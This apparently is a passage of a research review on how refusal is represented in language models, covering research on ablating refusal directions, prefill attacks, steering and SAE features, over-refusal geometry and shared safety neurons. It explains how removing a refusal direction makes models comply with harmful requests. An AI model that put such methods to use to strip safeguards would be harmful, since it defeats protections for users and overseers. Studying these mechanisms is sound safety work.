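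In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues also found a loss that MMLU did not detect. An attacker can sometimes write the opening words of a model's response, which leads the model to continue with content it would otherwise refuse. The researchers asked models whether they had meant to give their responses, both with and without such forced openings. Qwen3-14B claimed 84% of its ordinary responses as intended but only 42% of those with a forced opening. With the refusal direction removed, it claimed about 74% of both, so its answers no longer distinguished between them.

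As a control, removing a random direction from Qwen3-14B closed the gap just as completely as removing the refusal direction. In Gemma-3-27B, the gap was 13 points originally, 18 on average after removing a random direction, and 2 after removing the refusal direction. The refusal direction therefore has a specific role in Gemma-3-27B, but not clearly in Qwen3-14B.

### Larger losses in reasoning models

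Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they respond, so they can settle on a refusal partway through. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025, revised 2026), Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi studied two small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, along with Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They resampled the final response, either keeping one chain of thought fixed or having the model rewrite its reasoning too. The model refused or complied much more consistently when the chain of thought was fixed, which shows that the reasoning influences the decision.

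They estimated one refusal direction from the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought, and the two generally had low cosine similarity. Removing either made all four models comply more often with harmful requests, though less reliably than in ordinary chat models. They then measured how removing the chain-of-thought direction affected scores on three benchmarks: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and the Mini version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (a mix of difficult reasoning tasks). Scores fell in 10 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, typically by 5–30% of the original score.

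Yamaguchi and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal and general capability are partly entangled in reasoning models. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, ten or more of the 12 would fall about 2% of the time, although results from the same model aren't fully independent. Individual results are less reliable, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and each is worth more than three points. A larger problem is that Yamaguchi and colleagues report no random-direction control, so removing any direction might do similar damage.

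The length of a model's reasoning could by itself make damage from removing the refusal direction visible. Suppose the removal causes one fatal error in every thousand reasoning steps. A model that answers with a single letter would lose about 0.1% of its correct answers, while one that needs 200 consecutive steps would keep $0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$ of them, an 18% loss. This overstates the effect, because real models catch some of their own errors, but it shows how the same small disturbance could go unnoticed on MMLU and still clearly lower scores on AIME.

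The direction may also contain more than refusal. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' examples, chains of thought that ended in refusal often began by describing the user's request, while those that ended in compliance tended to start on the task. A direction estimated from that contrast could include something like "working on the problem", which a model also needs for mathematics. Yamaguchi and colleagues also selected directions for their effect on refusal and for coherent output, but did not use Arditi and colleagues' check for changes on harmless prompts.

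Results from GPT-OSS-20B suggest that removing a direction taken from the chain of thought isn't always more damaging than removing one taken from the end of the prompt. On harmful prompts, the model normally failed to finish 2% of its generations. That rose to 4% with the chain-of-thought direction removed and to 40% with the end-of-prompt direction removed. Some of its reasoning got stuck in loops or turned into gibberish.

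Both recent studies tested Qwen3-8B, but they removed different directions and used different benchmarks, so their results are not a fair comparison. Nguyen and colleagues limited MMLU answers to four tokens and found that accuracy rose slightly after they removed their direction, from 69.4% to 70.1%. To isolate the effect of answer length, researchers would have to remove one direction from one model and test it on the same questions with and without a chain of thought, using random directions as a control.

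### Whether there is one direction at all

Some of the damage could come from a poor estimate of the direction, because a difference-in-means direction can contain more than refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Tom Wollschläger and colleagues, tests this in seven Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The researchers used optimisation to find directions that control refusal and can be removed without changing responses to harmless prompts.

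These optimised directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference-in-means ones, and removing them did less damage. The average drop on TruthfulQA was 3.1 points instead of 5.5. In Llama 3 8B, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered MMLU from 58.1% to 55.5%, while removing the optimised one left it at 58.2%. Part of the apparent entanglement therefore came from how the direction was estimated. But TruthfulQA scores still fell in all seven models, so refusing a request and rejecting a false premise may rely on some of the same mechanisms.

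Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They started from $N$ perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ and considered every combination with no negative coefficients:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

A *refusal cone* is a cone of directions, any of which reduces refusal when removed and induces it when added. The researchers found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in the models they tested. Directions from the larger cones were less reliable, especially in small models.

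A toy example shows how one model can have many "single" refusal directions. Suppose harmful requests produce a signal of 1 along each of two perpendicular directions, and a later layer adds the signals and refuses if the total exceeds 1.5. Removing either direction, or any direction between them, leaves a total of at most 1, so the refusal stops. Removing the one halfway between them, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, leaves 0. But removing $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves the total at 2, so the model still refuses. An experimenter who tried only one of the successful directions could conclude that refusal was one-dimensional.

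### Why perpendicular directions can still affect each other

The perpendicular directions in a cone might look like separate mechanisms. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit directions, removing $v$ from an activation $x$ doesn't change the reading along $r$:

$$r\cdot\big(x - (v\cdot x)\,v\big) = r\cdot x.$$

This holds only at the layer where the removal happens. Suppose the next layer reads the value along $v$, applies some function $g$ to it, and writes the result along $r$. The new activation $x'$ then satisfies

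$$r\cdot x' = r\cdot x + g(v\cdot x).$$

Removing $v$ beforehand turns the last term into $g(0)$, so the value along $r$ changes even though $v$ and $r$ are perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of indirect influence between perpendicular refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B.

Their stricter standard, representational independence, compares activations at every layer. If $x^{(l)}$ is the normal activation at layer $l$ and $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ is the activation when $v$ has been removed throughout the network, the standard requires

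$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, r\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-v}, r\big)$$

at every layer, and the same with $r$ and $v$ swapped. The researchers searched for directions that came close to meeting it and found several per model. Each reduced refusal more than a random direction did, though the effect weakened as they required independence from more directions.

In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these independent directions together reduced refusal more than removing one. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not have this effect, which suggests that the independent directions act on different parts of the refusal mechanism. An optimiser might still find directions that a model rarely uses, but changes to the prompt alone could suppress one of the independent directions, so at least that one responds to input. The benchmark scores cover only the removal of one direction at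 a time, so they don't show what else the model would lose if the whole set were removed.

### A dominant direction and smaller ones

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks and compared its activations before and after. At each layer, they fitted a linear map $Wx + b$ from the old activations to the new ones, then used singular value decomposition to split the change, $W - I$, into perpendicular directions ordered by size.

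The largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and words about harmful subjects activated it most. Smaller directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks, such as a fictional setting or a mention of ChatGPT. When Pan and colleagues removed one of the smaller directions, the model lost its new ability to refuse one family of jailbreaks but still refused others. Removing the largest direction in a later layer eliminated the fine-tuned model's refusals.

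They measured side effects with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On ordinary instruction data, the fine-tuned model scored 6.59. Removing the dominant direction raised this to 7.04, and removing the jailbreak-specific direction, which has a narrower effect on refusal, raised it to 7.32. Neither loss is large, since the original model scored 7.10. They also didn't remove a random direction for comparison, so it is hard to attribute the losses to safety features. The method finds only what this round of fine-tuning changed, so it misses any refusal features the model already had.

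### Harm recognition and harmful generation after the removal

Arditi and colleagues say it is unclear what their direction represents, and that it could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. They found that four base models, which had not yet been trained to chat or refuse, already expressed the direction strongly on harmful prompts and weakly on harmless ones. Safety training seems to have connected refusal to something that already tracked harmful requests. Probing studies have found separate directions for harm and refusal, but a direction estimated from harmful and harmless prompts may contain some of both.

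The benchmark tests don't show whether the edited models can still recognise harm. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B tended to disown forced responses when the forced opening was harmful, but not when it was harmless. Removing the refusal direction eliminated that tendency. The models may have stopped recognising the harm, or may have still recognised it but no longer acted on it.

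A model can still produce harmful content after it stops refusing, since Llama Guard 2 classified most of the edited Llama 3 8B's responses to harmful requests as unsafe. But that content isn't always usable. When Arditi and colleagues asked the edited Gemma 7B for a bomb tutorial, the main ingredients in its answer were baking soda and citric acid. These experiments can't show whether the ability to produce harmful content is separable from general skill, because the researchers removed only refusal. Testing that requires removing the ability itself and measuring what else is lost.

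## Steering towards refusal and its cost in usefulness

In steering, the reverse of ablation, researchers add a refusal direction to make the model refuse more and measure what else changes. Strong steering reduces both utility and willingness to help. Much of the lost utility seems to come simply from disturbing the model's activations, while over-refusal is harder to avoid because it partly shares a mechanism with the refusal of harmful requests.

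### Gains that grow linearly, losses that grow with the square

Safety steering grew out of representation engineering, which Andy Zou and colleagues proposed in 2023. They ran good and bad examples of a behaviour through a model, took the differences between the activations, and steered the model along the main direction of those differences. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024), Wolf, Wies and colleagues say the approach cut the success rate of adversarial attacks from 50% to less than 15%, but also made the model less useful.

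Wolf and colleagues built a theory of that cost. Their measure of alignment, $B$, is the probability of an aligned response minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. For harmful requests, refusing counts as aligned. What they call helpfulness is the probability that the model answers a question correctly, which is utility and not willingness to help. The theory makes three assumptions:

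- Steering changes the model's final layer by an amount proportional to the steering strength $r$.
- That change favours every aligned answer over every misaligned one by at least a fixed margin.
- On questions unrelated to the behaviour, the change is random noise, as likely to favour a wrong answer as the right one.

From the first two assumptions they derive a floor under alignment:

$$B(r) \ge \tanh\big(k\,r + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0\big).$$

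Here $B_0$ is the score without steering, and $k$ depends on the margin and on how strongly the final layer responds. The curve is nearly straight at first and flattens as it nears 1. If the model almost never gives an aligned response without steering, the curve also starts flat.

The first and third assumptions give a ceiling on the probability of a correct answer:

$$P(r) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,a\,\big(1+\tfrac{1}{2}c^2r^2\big)}.$$

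$P_0$ is the probability without steering, $c$ measures the size of the noise, and $a$ is a number below 1 that loosens the upper bound. The bound shows how the drop in score should grow with steering strength, but because it starts above the actual score, it doesn't strictly prove that weak steering lowers the score at all.

The square appears because noise helps some wrong answers and hurts others. Suppose a model gives the right answer 80% of the time and each of two wrong answers 10% of the time. Steering raises the score of one wrong answer by 1 and lowers the other by 1, and the model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. The right answer then falls to

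$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.1e + 0.1e^{-1}} \approx 72.2\%,$$

a loss of 7.8 points. With half the push, it falls to 78.0%, a loss of 2.0 points. The two changes nearly cancel when they are small, so only a second-order loss remains.

For a weak push, the gain in alignment is therefore roughly $g\,r$ and the loss of utility roughly $l\,r^2$, for some constants $g$ and $l$. At half the strength, these become

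$$g\,\frac{r}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\,g\,r \qquad\text{and}\qquad l\left(\frac{r}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{4}\,l\,r^2,$$

so halving the strength keeps half the gain at a quarter of the cost. A push that bought 40 points of alignment for 8 points of accuracy would, at half strength, buy 20 points for 2.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Llama 2 13B. They steered the pretrained version towards harmless and non-racist responses, and the chat version away from them. In each case alignment followed the predicted S-shaped curve. As steering grew stronger, the probability of correct answers on three MMLU subjects fell roughly as a parabola, and so did performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The same steering strength reversed the sign of the alignment score in every case, with only a modest loss on MMLU. They also checked the noise assumption directly. Steering changed the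 scores of wrong answers relative to the right answer by amounts that roughly followed a bell curve, and the spread grew in proportion to the steering strength.

The experiments support the shapes of the curves better than they support the constants. Wolf and colleagues fitted $k$ to the alignment curves and got values of 0.5 to 3, but direct measurements of the model's final layer suggested 0.1 to 0.4. They attribute the gap to measuring over a wider range of steering strengths than the one where behaviour changes most.

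The theory attributes the lost utility to noise, so it doesn't require safety and skill to share features. If shared features made steering towards refusal consistently lower the score of right answers, the loss would grow in proportion to the steering strength, and steering the opposite way would improve accuracy. In Wolf and colleagues' coding tests, performance instead peaked near zero steering and fell in both directions, as the theory predicts. This is evidence against strong entanglement between coding skill and the directions they tested, though noise could hide a small shared component.

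### Amplifying one refusal feature

Difference-in-means directions can contain more than refusal, and sparse autoencoders are meant to give cleaner ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$h = b + \sum_j z_j\,d_j + e.$$

Each feature $j$ has a fixed direction $d_j$ and an activity $z_j$, which is zero for most features on any token. The vector $b$ is constant, and $e$ is what the dictionary does not capture.

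O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 24,576 features on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, allowing 32 of them to be active at a time. They looked at which features were active while the model refused a single request, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and tested what happened when they amplified them. One feature raised refusals most consistently. To steer, they held that feature's activity at a constant $c$ on every token and left the rest alone, which gives

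$$h' = h + (c - z_j)\,d_j.$$

Amplifying an SAE feature still means adding a vector. On ordinary text, the refusal feature's activation $z_j$ is zero, so amplifying it adds the full steering vector.

The table shows the results of steering at two strengths, with a safety-minded system prompt for comparison. WildGuard is a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial, and XSTest consists of harmless questions that look alarming. Crescendo is an attack that works towards a harmful request over several turns.

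| Measure | Unsteered | System prompt | Weaker steering | Stronger steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Successful Crescendo attacks | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmless prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
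| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

O'Brien and colleagues found that the steered model refused none of the benchmark questions but answered more of them incorrectly, so over-refusal doesn't explain its lower scores. Accuracy fell in every MMLU category, including mathematics, and the model developed a strong bias towards option C.

These losses also grew much faster than quadratically. The stronger setting was only 20% higher than the weaker one, so quadratic growth would have made the loss about 1.4 times as large. Instead, the loss on MMLU more than tripled, from 10 points to 33, while refusals of harmful prompts rose by only five more points. Both settings were probably too strong for the halving rule, which holds for weak pushes. A smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B had a similar result, with refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts rising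 from 60% to 80% and MMLU falling from 68% to 59%.

O'Brien and colleagues raise the possibility that refusal and general skill are entangled, but they attribute these losses to the limits of feature steering in general, based on a control experiment. They amplified a different feature, which makes Phi-3 Mini bring up Western philosophy whatever the prompt. Benchmark accuracy fell again, sometimes by more than it had with the refusal feature, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Since amplifying a feature unrelated to refusal also lowered accuracy, the losses from refusal steering are not by themselves good evidence of entanglement.

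The control deserves a lot of weight, but it is a single feature. It was also active during the Molotov refusal, so it may be somewhat related to refusing. A stronger control would amplify many random features, each adjusted to disturb the activations by the same amount, to test whether the refusal feature does more damage than most of them. Until someone runs that comparison, the benchmark losses are poor evidence for entanglement, though they don't rule it out.

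### Why adding a direction costs more than removing it

Ablating a refusal direction barely affected most of the benchmarks that steering damaged here. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found the same asymmetry without an SAE. Adding a difference-in-means refusal direction to Llama 2 7B made it refuse more harmful requests, but also made it worse at MMLU, ARC's science questions and predicting ordinary text. In the same model, an ablation aimed at over-refusal left those scores nearly unchanged.

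The two interventions differ in size, which explains much of this. Ablation hardly changes the activations for ordinary text, which contain little of the refusal direction. Steering adds the same vector for an arithmetic problem as for a request to build a bomb. Ablation therefore tests whether a skill normally uses the direction, while steering tests whether the skill still works when a normally absent signal is added. Steering could easily disrupt a skill that doesn't use the direction.

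TruthfulQA is an exception. Ablating refusal lowered scores in every model that Arditi and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues added refusal and raised the score from 45.3 to 64.6, measured by overlap with reference answers. They saw the steered model become more conservative and more inclined to decline, which the benchmark rewards. TruthfulQA scores therefore depend partly on how readily a model refuses. Steering towards refusal still lowered the score in Phi-3 Mini, where general damage may have outweighed any benefit from caution.

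Training is another way to test whether more refusal has to reduce usefulness. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared three steering methods with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. They used the same safety data for each method and averaged the results over three Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The unsteered models complied with a role-play jailbreak 41% of the time, refused 21% of harmless XSTest prompts and scored 65.9% on MMLU.

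Two simple steering methods had almost no effect on safety or usefulness. A more elaborate one, flow-based steering, cut the jailbreak's success to 31%, but over-refusal rose to 28% and MMLU fell to 61.6%. DPO cut the jailbreak's success to 3% with an MMLU score of 65.3%. It therefore improved safety far more with a much smaller loss of utility, although HumanEval fell from 74.7% to 71.3%. The MMLU loss under flow-based steering can't be an unavoidable result of refusing more. The comparison doesn't show that over-refusal is avoidable, however, since it rose by about seven points under both methods.

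Steering compared better with DPO when safety data was scarce. On the smallest model, flow-based steering sometimes matched or beat DPO with only a small, carefully filtered set of examples. DPO kept improving with more data, while the two simple steering methods hardly improved.

### Steering only when a request looks harmful

If the damage comes from steering on every token of every prompt, one remedy is to steer only when needed. O'Brien and colleagues suggested steering only the borderline prompts that a classifier was unsure about. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a more selective system for two small pretrained Qwen3.5 models.

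REINS steers a model towards refusal in two ways. For each harmful prompt, it uses the start of the response the model would otherwise give to find the SAE features that most support that response, and switches them off. It also amplifies a fixed set of features that are active when the model writes refusals, but only for the first part of the response. Ding and colleagues chose these features because they were more active in refusals than in either ordinary or harmful answers. An optional gate applies both steps only to prompts it classifies as high-risk.

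One test of REINS used 900 harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks, such as money laundering presented as managing a film's crowdfunding campaign. Earlier SAE methods often failed on these requests. Some steered too weakly to change the response, and others made the text incoherent, so a judge scored it as harmless even though the model hadn't refused. REINS produced many more coherent refusals and largely preserved scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two harder knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Adding the gate made the side effects minimal.

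The result without the gate is more informative about separability, because the intervention was active during the benchmarks. A gated system keeps its scores mainly by not steering on ordinary prompts, which would work even if refusal and skill were thoroughly entangled. But the gate must reliably detect harm from the prompt. Probes often do this poorly on unfamiliar or disguised requests, and the system steers at full strength on every harmless request that the gate misclassifies as harmful.

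Guan and colleagues also tried a conditional safeguard that reads activations without changing them. They fine-tuned a DPO-trained Qwen2.5-14B on harmless data, which raised the average success rate of jailbreaks against it to 50%. Withholding every response that a probe flagged as unsafe cut that rate to 4%, with only a small increase in over-refusal. In their comparison of monitors, text classifiers were more accurate than probes overall, but probes need much less computation because they reuse activations the model has already produced.

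### Eleven refusal directions and one trade-off

Over-refusal is the most direct test of whether harmlessness can be separated from willingness to help, because refusing is right for some requests and wrong for others. If correct refusals and over-refusals used separate mechanisms, it should be possible to increase one without increasing the other.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* looks for such a difference in 11 refusal directions. Some come from harmful requests, such as requests for hate speech or help with crimes. Others come from requests that a model should decline or question because they are incomplete, need abilities it lacks or assume it has a body. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular.

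Those cosines are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers computed each direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for prompts of one kind, and they used the same pool of harmless prompts for ten of the 11 directions. If the harmless average and the averages for two kinds of refusal are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5. Two kinds of refusal with nothing special in common could therefore have a cosine of about 0.5 just because both directions start from the same harmless average.

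When the researchers steered along these directions, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. At the strengths they chose for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. Differences between directions can't be seen when the model refuses nearly everything, so the results at weaker strengths are more useful. At one weaker strength, the model refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction. This was mostly because the same strength had a larger effect along some directions than others. The direction for requests that assume a body needed twice the strength of the crime direction to make the model refuse 66% of harmless prompts. When each direction reached that rate, the model refused 100% of harmful prompts with the body direction and 98% with the crime direction.

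So the directions seem to follow roughly the same trade-off, and some move along it faster than others as steering gets stronger. But the evidence is limited because even at the weakest setting, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 89% of harmful prompts, which left little room for one to do better than another.

An SAE analysis suggests why the directions behave alike. For each kind of refusal, the researchers listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused prompts from answered ones, and about 880 features appeared on all 11 lists. They describe these as a common core, with smaller sets for particular topics and styles of refusal. The shared pool of harmless prompts may also inflate this overlap.

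Removing directions (ablation) gave much less uniform results than adding them. With a single direction removed, Qwen 7B answered between 1% and 74% of the harmful prompts it normally refused, depending on the direction.

### Where over-refusal sits

None of those 11 directions isolates over-refusal. The one labelled over-refusal contrasts unsafe prompts from the XSTest benchmark with safe ones. An appendix to the same paper makes the relevant comparison, between harmless prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered. The resulting over-refusal direction had a cosine of only about 0.1 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. Estimates from separate halves of the data agreed at 0.77, so noise alone doesn't explain the low cosine.

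That over-refusal direction didn't carry over well to other data, since its cosine with an over-refusal direction from XSTest was only 0.15. That estimate is noisy because XSTest supplied only 23 wrongly refused prompts, but the mismatch could also mean that over-refusal has no single direction.

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating the question "How do you synthesise chlorine gas at home?" into French, and counted a refusal to translate as over-refusal. In the middle layers, the activations grouped mainly by task. Activations for wrongly refused translation requests were close to those for translation requests the model answered, rather than to those for harmful requests it refused.

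The average over-refusal direction differed between tasks and had a cosine of at most about 0.4 with the harmful-refusal direction. Harmful-refusal directions were much more alike across tasks, and a single direction captured about 80% of their variation. Accounting for 80% of the variation among the activations also took more perpendicular directions for over-refusal than for harmful refusal. Maskey and colleagues conclude that harmful refusal is task-agnostic, while over-refusal depends on the task and spans more dimensions.

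Ablating the general harmful-refusal direction reduced over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but it reduced refusals of harmful requests even more, from 65% to 20%. Steering separately for each task eliminated over-refusal and left refusals of harmful requests at 30%. This was a better trade-off, but the model still lost more than half of its correct refusals.

The evidence that the direction for over-refusal depends on the task is also limited. The main analysis had 48 wrongly refused prompts, all from translation and sentiment analysis. Maskey and colleagues found similar task groupings in a Qwen and a Gemma model. This supports the idea that activations are organised by task, but it is weaker evidence that over-refusal has a different direction in each task.

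### Removing over-refusal without removing refusal

Wang and colleagues had already tried to separate the two in five Llama and Gemma chat models. They computed one difference-in-means direction from harmful prompts and another, $w$, from harmless prompts that the models tended to refuse. Ablating $w$ from Llama 2 7B fixed its over-refusal on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. But the model's compliance with harmful requests also rose from 2% to 46%, which shows that the two directions overlapped.

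They then removed the overlap by subtracting from $w$ its component along the direction for refusing harmful requests. Ablating the corrected direction, $w'$, raised Llama 2 7B's compliance with the OR-Bench prompts from 15% to 66%, while its compliance with harmful requests stayed at about 3%. Across all five models, compliance with OR-Bench prompts rose by 13 to 51 points. In the main tests, compliance with harmful requests rose by no more than four points, and MMLU scores fell by less than one point.

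By the removal test, part of over-refusal is separable from both harmful refusal and utility. The finding on utility partly reflects selection, because Wang and colleagues had discarded candidate directions that noticeably shifted the models' outputs. A third of the OR-Bench prompts were also still refused, and in another test Llama 2 7B still declined to answer a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. Leaving some of the overlap with harmful refusal in the ablated direction made the model answer that question, but it also made most of the models comply with harmful requests more often. In Llama 2 13B, over-refusal fell much further before harmful compliance rose, so the amount of overlap depends on the model.

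### Whether the findings conflict

One study finds that all refusal directions give the same trade-off, while two others find that over-refusal has a distinct geometry. A small hypothetical network shows how both can be true. Suppose it adds two signals, $x$ for danger and $y$ for superficial resemblance to a dangerous request, and refuses if their sum exceeds 1. Harmful requests have $(x, y) = (1.5, 0)$, harmless requests that look alarming have $(0.4, 0.8)$, and ordinary requests have $(0, 0)$. The network refuses the first two groups, and the directions from ordinary requests to each of them have a cosine similarity of about 0.45.

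Adding a constant to either $x$ or $y$ raises every total by the same amount, so the network starts refusing the same ordinary requests in the same order. Steering along any mixture of the two gives the same trade-off, only faster or slower. Someone who tested the network only by steering would conclude that it had a single refusal control.

Ablation distinguishes the two signals. Removing $x$ ends both kinds of refusal. Removing $y$ leaves harmful requests at 1.5, which the network still refuses, and lowers alarming but harmless requests to 0.4, which it answers. Removing the uncorrected over-refusal direction, $(0.4, 0.8)$, moves harmful requests to $(1.2, -0.6)$, a total of 0.6, so the network complies with them. Wang and colleagues saw this failure before they corrected for the overlap.

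Real models are surely more complicated, and nobody has shown that they add signals in this way. If Maskey and colleagues are right, $y$ would also have to be a different signal for each task, and correcting one over-refusal direction would fix only some kinds of over-refusal. Wang and colleagues' results fit this. In Llama 2 7B, the corrected direction raised compliance by 51 points on the benchmark they had used to find it, 29 on difficult XSTest questions, and only 6 on a third set of harmless prompts.

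## Neurons shared by helpfulness and harmlessness

Experiments on refusal directions reveal little about what a model uses to be helpful. Two studies made a more direct comparison by training one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then checking which neurons matter in each. Both found that the goals share many neurons. Copying those neurons' activations from one model to another makes the second model more helpful and less safe, or the reverse. But this trade-off appears mainly when the model must choose between answering and refusing, and sharing neurons doesn't mean the two goals have to conflict.

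### Copying activations from one model to another

Activation patching tests how a chosen group of neurons affects a model's behavior. Researchers run two models on the same prompt and replace the group's activations in the second model with those recorded from the first. The rest of the second model computes as usual. If the second model then behaves more like the first, the chosen neurons account for at least part of the difference in behavior.

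Patching experiments usually look at a single predicted token, but harmlessness depends on the whole response. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore repeated the patching for every token. Each time the patched model chose a token, both models read the text with that token added, and the researchers copied activations into the patched model again.

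The method assumes that a given neuron has the same function in both models. To ensure this, Chen and colleagues trained the models with (IA)³, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a multiplier for each neuron's activation. Llama 2 7B has about 352,000 neurons, so it needed that many multipliers.

### Finding the neurons that safety training changes

Chen and colleagues started with pretrained versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They trained each one on chat conversations, then used DPO to make it safer, with the harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected in 2022. The chat model and the safety-trained model then read the same responses, and each neuron $i$ got a change score:

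$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a_i^{\text{chat}}(t) - a_i^{\text{safe}}(t)\big)^2}.$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$, and $T$ is the number of response tokens, about 40,000. A neuron whose activation differed by 0.1 at every token would score 0.1. Only 876 neurons in Llama 2 scored above 0.1, so safety training changed few neurons substantially.

The researchers called the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons in each model its safety neurons. They make up 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. The researchers measured harmlessness with a cost model, a separate network that gives safer responses lower scores. It gave −19.6 to a refusal to help steal an ambulance and 23.4 to a list of pranks to play on someone senile.

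Copying the safety neurons' activations into the chat version of Llama 2 lowered its average harmfulness score from −2.4 to −12.0 on BeaverTails, a set of prompts for testing safety. The fully safety-trained model scored −11.8. Chen and colleagues report that patching restored over 90% of safety performance, but this figure seems to compare the two models' scores directly, not their improvements over the unpatched model. Patching recovered 102% of the improvement from safety training in Llama 2, 97% in Mistral and 81% in Gemma. On HarmBench, it recovered 71–82%.

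Patching random neurons from the same layers had no effect on safety, so the result depends on which 20,000 neurons are patched. Patching the safety neurons left the chat models' perplexity on Wikipedia text almost unchanged. But perplexity is a narrow measure of utility, and the preprint has no reasoning or knowledge benchmarks for the patched models.

Individual safety neurons don't seem to represent safety concepts. Chen and colleagues found that the top ones promote food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety. Other neurons also carry information about harm. A classifier using 1,500 safety neurons predicted whether a response would be harmful with 79.4% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for one using 1,500 random neurons. The safety neurons therefore differ from other neurons in their effect on behaviour more than in the information they carry.

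### Comparing the neurons for different goals

Chen and colleagues then repeated the training with seven preference datasets: two about safety, two about helpfulness, two about reasoning and one about extracting information from text. They ranked the neurons by change score for each dataset and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

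In Llama 2, the rankings for safety and helpfulness were highly correlated with each other but much less so with those for reasoning and information extraction. Mistral gave similar results. Gemma was an exception on one safety dataset. The researchers attribute this to the dataset having only 740 examples, too few to train a model with so many neurons.

About 15,000 neurons were important for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained one model for each goal and copied these neurons' activations between the two models. They scored helpfulness with a reward model (Bai and colleagues called this kind of network a preference model). The table lists the changes reported in the 2024 preprint.

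| Model | Activations copied | Change in reward (higher is more helpful) | Change in cost (higher is less safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | helpful into harmless | +9.3 | +9.7 |
| Llama 2 | harmless into helpful | −3.5 | −12.9 |
| Mistral | helpful into harmless | +7.3 | +7.4 |
| Mistral | harmless into helpful | −1.1 | −11.9 |
| Gemma | helpful into harmless | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Gemma | harmless into helpful | −2.9 | −8.3 |

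Every patch improved either helpfulness or harmlessness and worsened the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax arises because the two goals need different activation patterns in the same neurons. They kept this explanation in the 2025 published version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*.

The trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness depended on the direction of the patch. When the researchers copied helpful activations into the harmless model, the cost rose by 1.0 to 1.3 points for each point of reward gained. When they copied harmless activations into the helpful model, the cost fell by 2.9 to 10.8 points for each point of reward lost. Mistral kept most of its measured helpfulness despite a large gain in safety. The patches start from different models, so the rates needn't match exactly, but such a large difference is hard to explain if changing the shared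 neurons' activations trades one goal for the other at a fixed rate.

The choice of prompts also limits the conclusion. Chen and colleagues measured both scores on BeaverTails, where many of the questions invite a harmful answer. A compliant answer to such a question is both helpful to the user and unsafe, so almost anything that makes a model more compliant will raise both scores. The experiment shows that the shared neurons affect whether a model complies with these questions. The researchers didn't swap activations on ordinary requests, so we can't conclude that making a model safer also makes it worse at helping someone plan a holiday or fix a spreadsheet.

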